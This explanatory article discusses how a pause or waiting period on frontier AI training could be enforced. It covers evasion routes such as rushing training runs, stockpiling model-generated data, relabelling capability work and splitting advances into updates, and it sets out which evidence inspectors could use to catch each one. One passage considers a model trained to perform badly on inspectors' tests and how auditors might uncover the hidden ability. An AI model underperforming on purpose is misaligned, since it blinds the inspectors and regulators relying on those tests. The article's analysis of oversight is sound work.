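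The easiest way for a company to evade a pause it expects is to finish its training run first. This breaks no rule, but the company may skip tests to do it. A waiting period that starts when training ends also leaves a gap, because the developer can use the model before then. Heron's developer, for example, could use a nearly finished copy for research in early June, while training was still officially under way.

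A developer could also stockpile training data before a pause by having its best model write millions of problems and solutions, then train the next model on them afterwards. The AI Futures Project considers this one of the two main weaknesses of a complete halt to training. The other is that engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Companies could also pay outsiders to generate data during the halt, or train on records of how customers use their models, and the group would ban both practices.

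Relabelling capability research as safety work is harder to prevent, since the two often overlap. The AI Futures Project's main remedy is compulsory publication, but a company might keep its newest code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the results less useful. The group suggests initially requiring companies to devote about 5% of their computing power to safety research, so that little would be lost if they spent all of it on capability research instead. Auditors could then approve exceptions for sensitive code and adjust the rules before the share increased.

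Amodei's waiting period applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer might evade it by dividing one advance into ten updates and claiming that none of them qualifies. To catch this, an inspector would have to measure each update's total gain over the last model that completed the waiting period.

The developer could respond by training the model to do badly on the inspector's tests. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect this. Inspectors could give the model extra training on AI research tasks to bring out any hidden ability, and have AI auditors search the developer's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

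Amodei's rule allows the use of an older model, so nobody has to hide it. The inspector only has to check that the new model isn't helping too. The AI Futures Project expects that auditors could learn to recognise when a model is assisting with AI research, but an engineer who asks Heron for advice and retypes the advice elsewhere might leave very little trace.

The following table gives a rough judgement of which evidence could reveal each method. Compute records list which chips ran which jobs and when.

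| Method | What an inspector would have to see | Compute records | Embedded evaluators | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing beforehand | The original schedule and any skipped tests | Show a surge in work but not the reason | Likely to notice | Could explain the motive |
| Using an unfinished model | The exact copy of the model behind each research job | Only if they identify the copy | Likely, with access to the logs | Could report it |
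| Stockpiling data | Who made each dataset, when and with which model | Show heavy model use that no customer paid for | Likely, if they can inspect stored data and contracts | Could reveal outside suppliers |
| Relabelling research | The code, the results and where the company later used them | Almost no help | Could judge many cases, but would face disputes | Could reveal the real purpose |
| Splitting a model into updates | The total gain since the last wait | Show continued training but not capability | Yes, if they run their own tests | Could reveal a deliberate plan |
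| Secretly using the new model alongside an older one | Which model answered each research request | Yes, if the logs are complete | Likely, except for informal use | Probably the best evidence of informal use |

Rules about computing power are the easiest to enforce. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough to check how a company allocates its chips if the penalties for cheating were harsh, but it would prefer auditors inside the company. For an international agreement, it wants equipment that monitors data centres directly, because a government could hide chips or tamper with the machines.

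### How much have evaluators been allowed to see?

WPXI reports that Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff for its November study of how quickly the company's models are improving. The AI Futures Project describes METR's access to Anthropic's systems as employee-level. The blogger thezvi argues that companies are doing useful things but have not fully delivered the "employee-like access" they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

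METR would need more detailed access to enforce a 14-day wait than it needed to measure a trend over a year. Interviews and summary data can show that development has become faster. But an evaluator would need records of individual research jobs, and the freedom to choose which ones to examine, to show that nobody used a new model for capability research during the wait.

Written reports are a weak substitute for a pause. Thezvi worries that a company could meet a legal requirement for risk reports without being candid. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law but actually follows a separate policy.

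### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, whose AI video company is much smaller than Anthropic, objects that frontier companies can afford large legal teams. He expects them to write the rules and then "close the club" behind them.

The wait itself should favour newcomers, because it delays the companies with the most advanced models, and a newcomer that is well behind might not have to wait at all. The surrounding requirements, such as audits and embedded evaluators, are more likely to favour large companies. They cost a small laboratory a much larger share of its budget, and a large company has more influence over what counts as a frontier model. A high threshold for coverage would address much of this concern, provided that it rose as ordinary models became more powerful.

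Le Pogam also distrusts the officials who would enforce the rules. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking a model, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that officials can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would give them the power anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

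The AI Futures Project recognises that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, since an assessor's bias would be hard to prove. A limit on computing power or a waiting period of fixed length would treat every company alike, but Amodei's version of the waiting period lets an agency lengthen it substantially. Requiring any increase to apply to every frontier developer would make favouritism harder. It would also stop the agency from responding to a problem with one model, so a law might need a separate power for that, with a right of appeal.

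### Which costs fall when everyone has to pause?

If every American frontier developer has to pause, none of them loses much ground to the others. Customers have less reason to switch, and executives can accept a delay without losing the market to Google or OpenAI. A company that finished a model the day before the rule took effect would still gain a small advantage.

Customers may lose more benefits when every company holds back a model than when Anthropic alone does, because they can no longer buy a similar one from a competitor. The overhang and the cost of the inspectors also remain.

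A domestic rule doesn't remove foreign competition, one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause. Including China would reduce this problem, but the two countries would have to agree on inspectors and pay for much stricter monitoring. In Gan's scenario, a joint 12-month pause is hardly safer than an American one, with a 27% chance of catastrophe compared with 29%. But a joint pause can last longer without either country overtaking the other. A joint 24-month pause lowers the chance to 7%, again assuming that the first country to finish can remove the danger from the other's AI.
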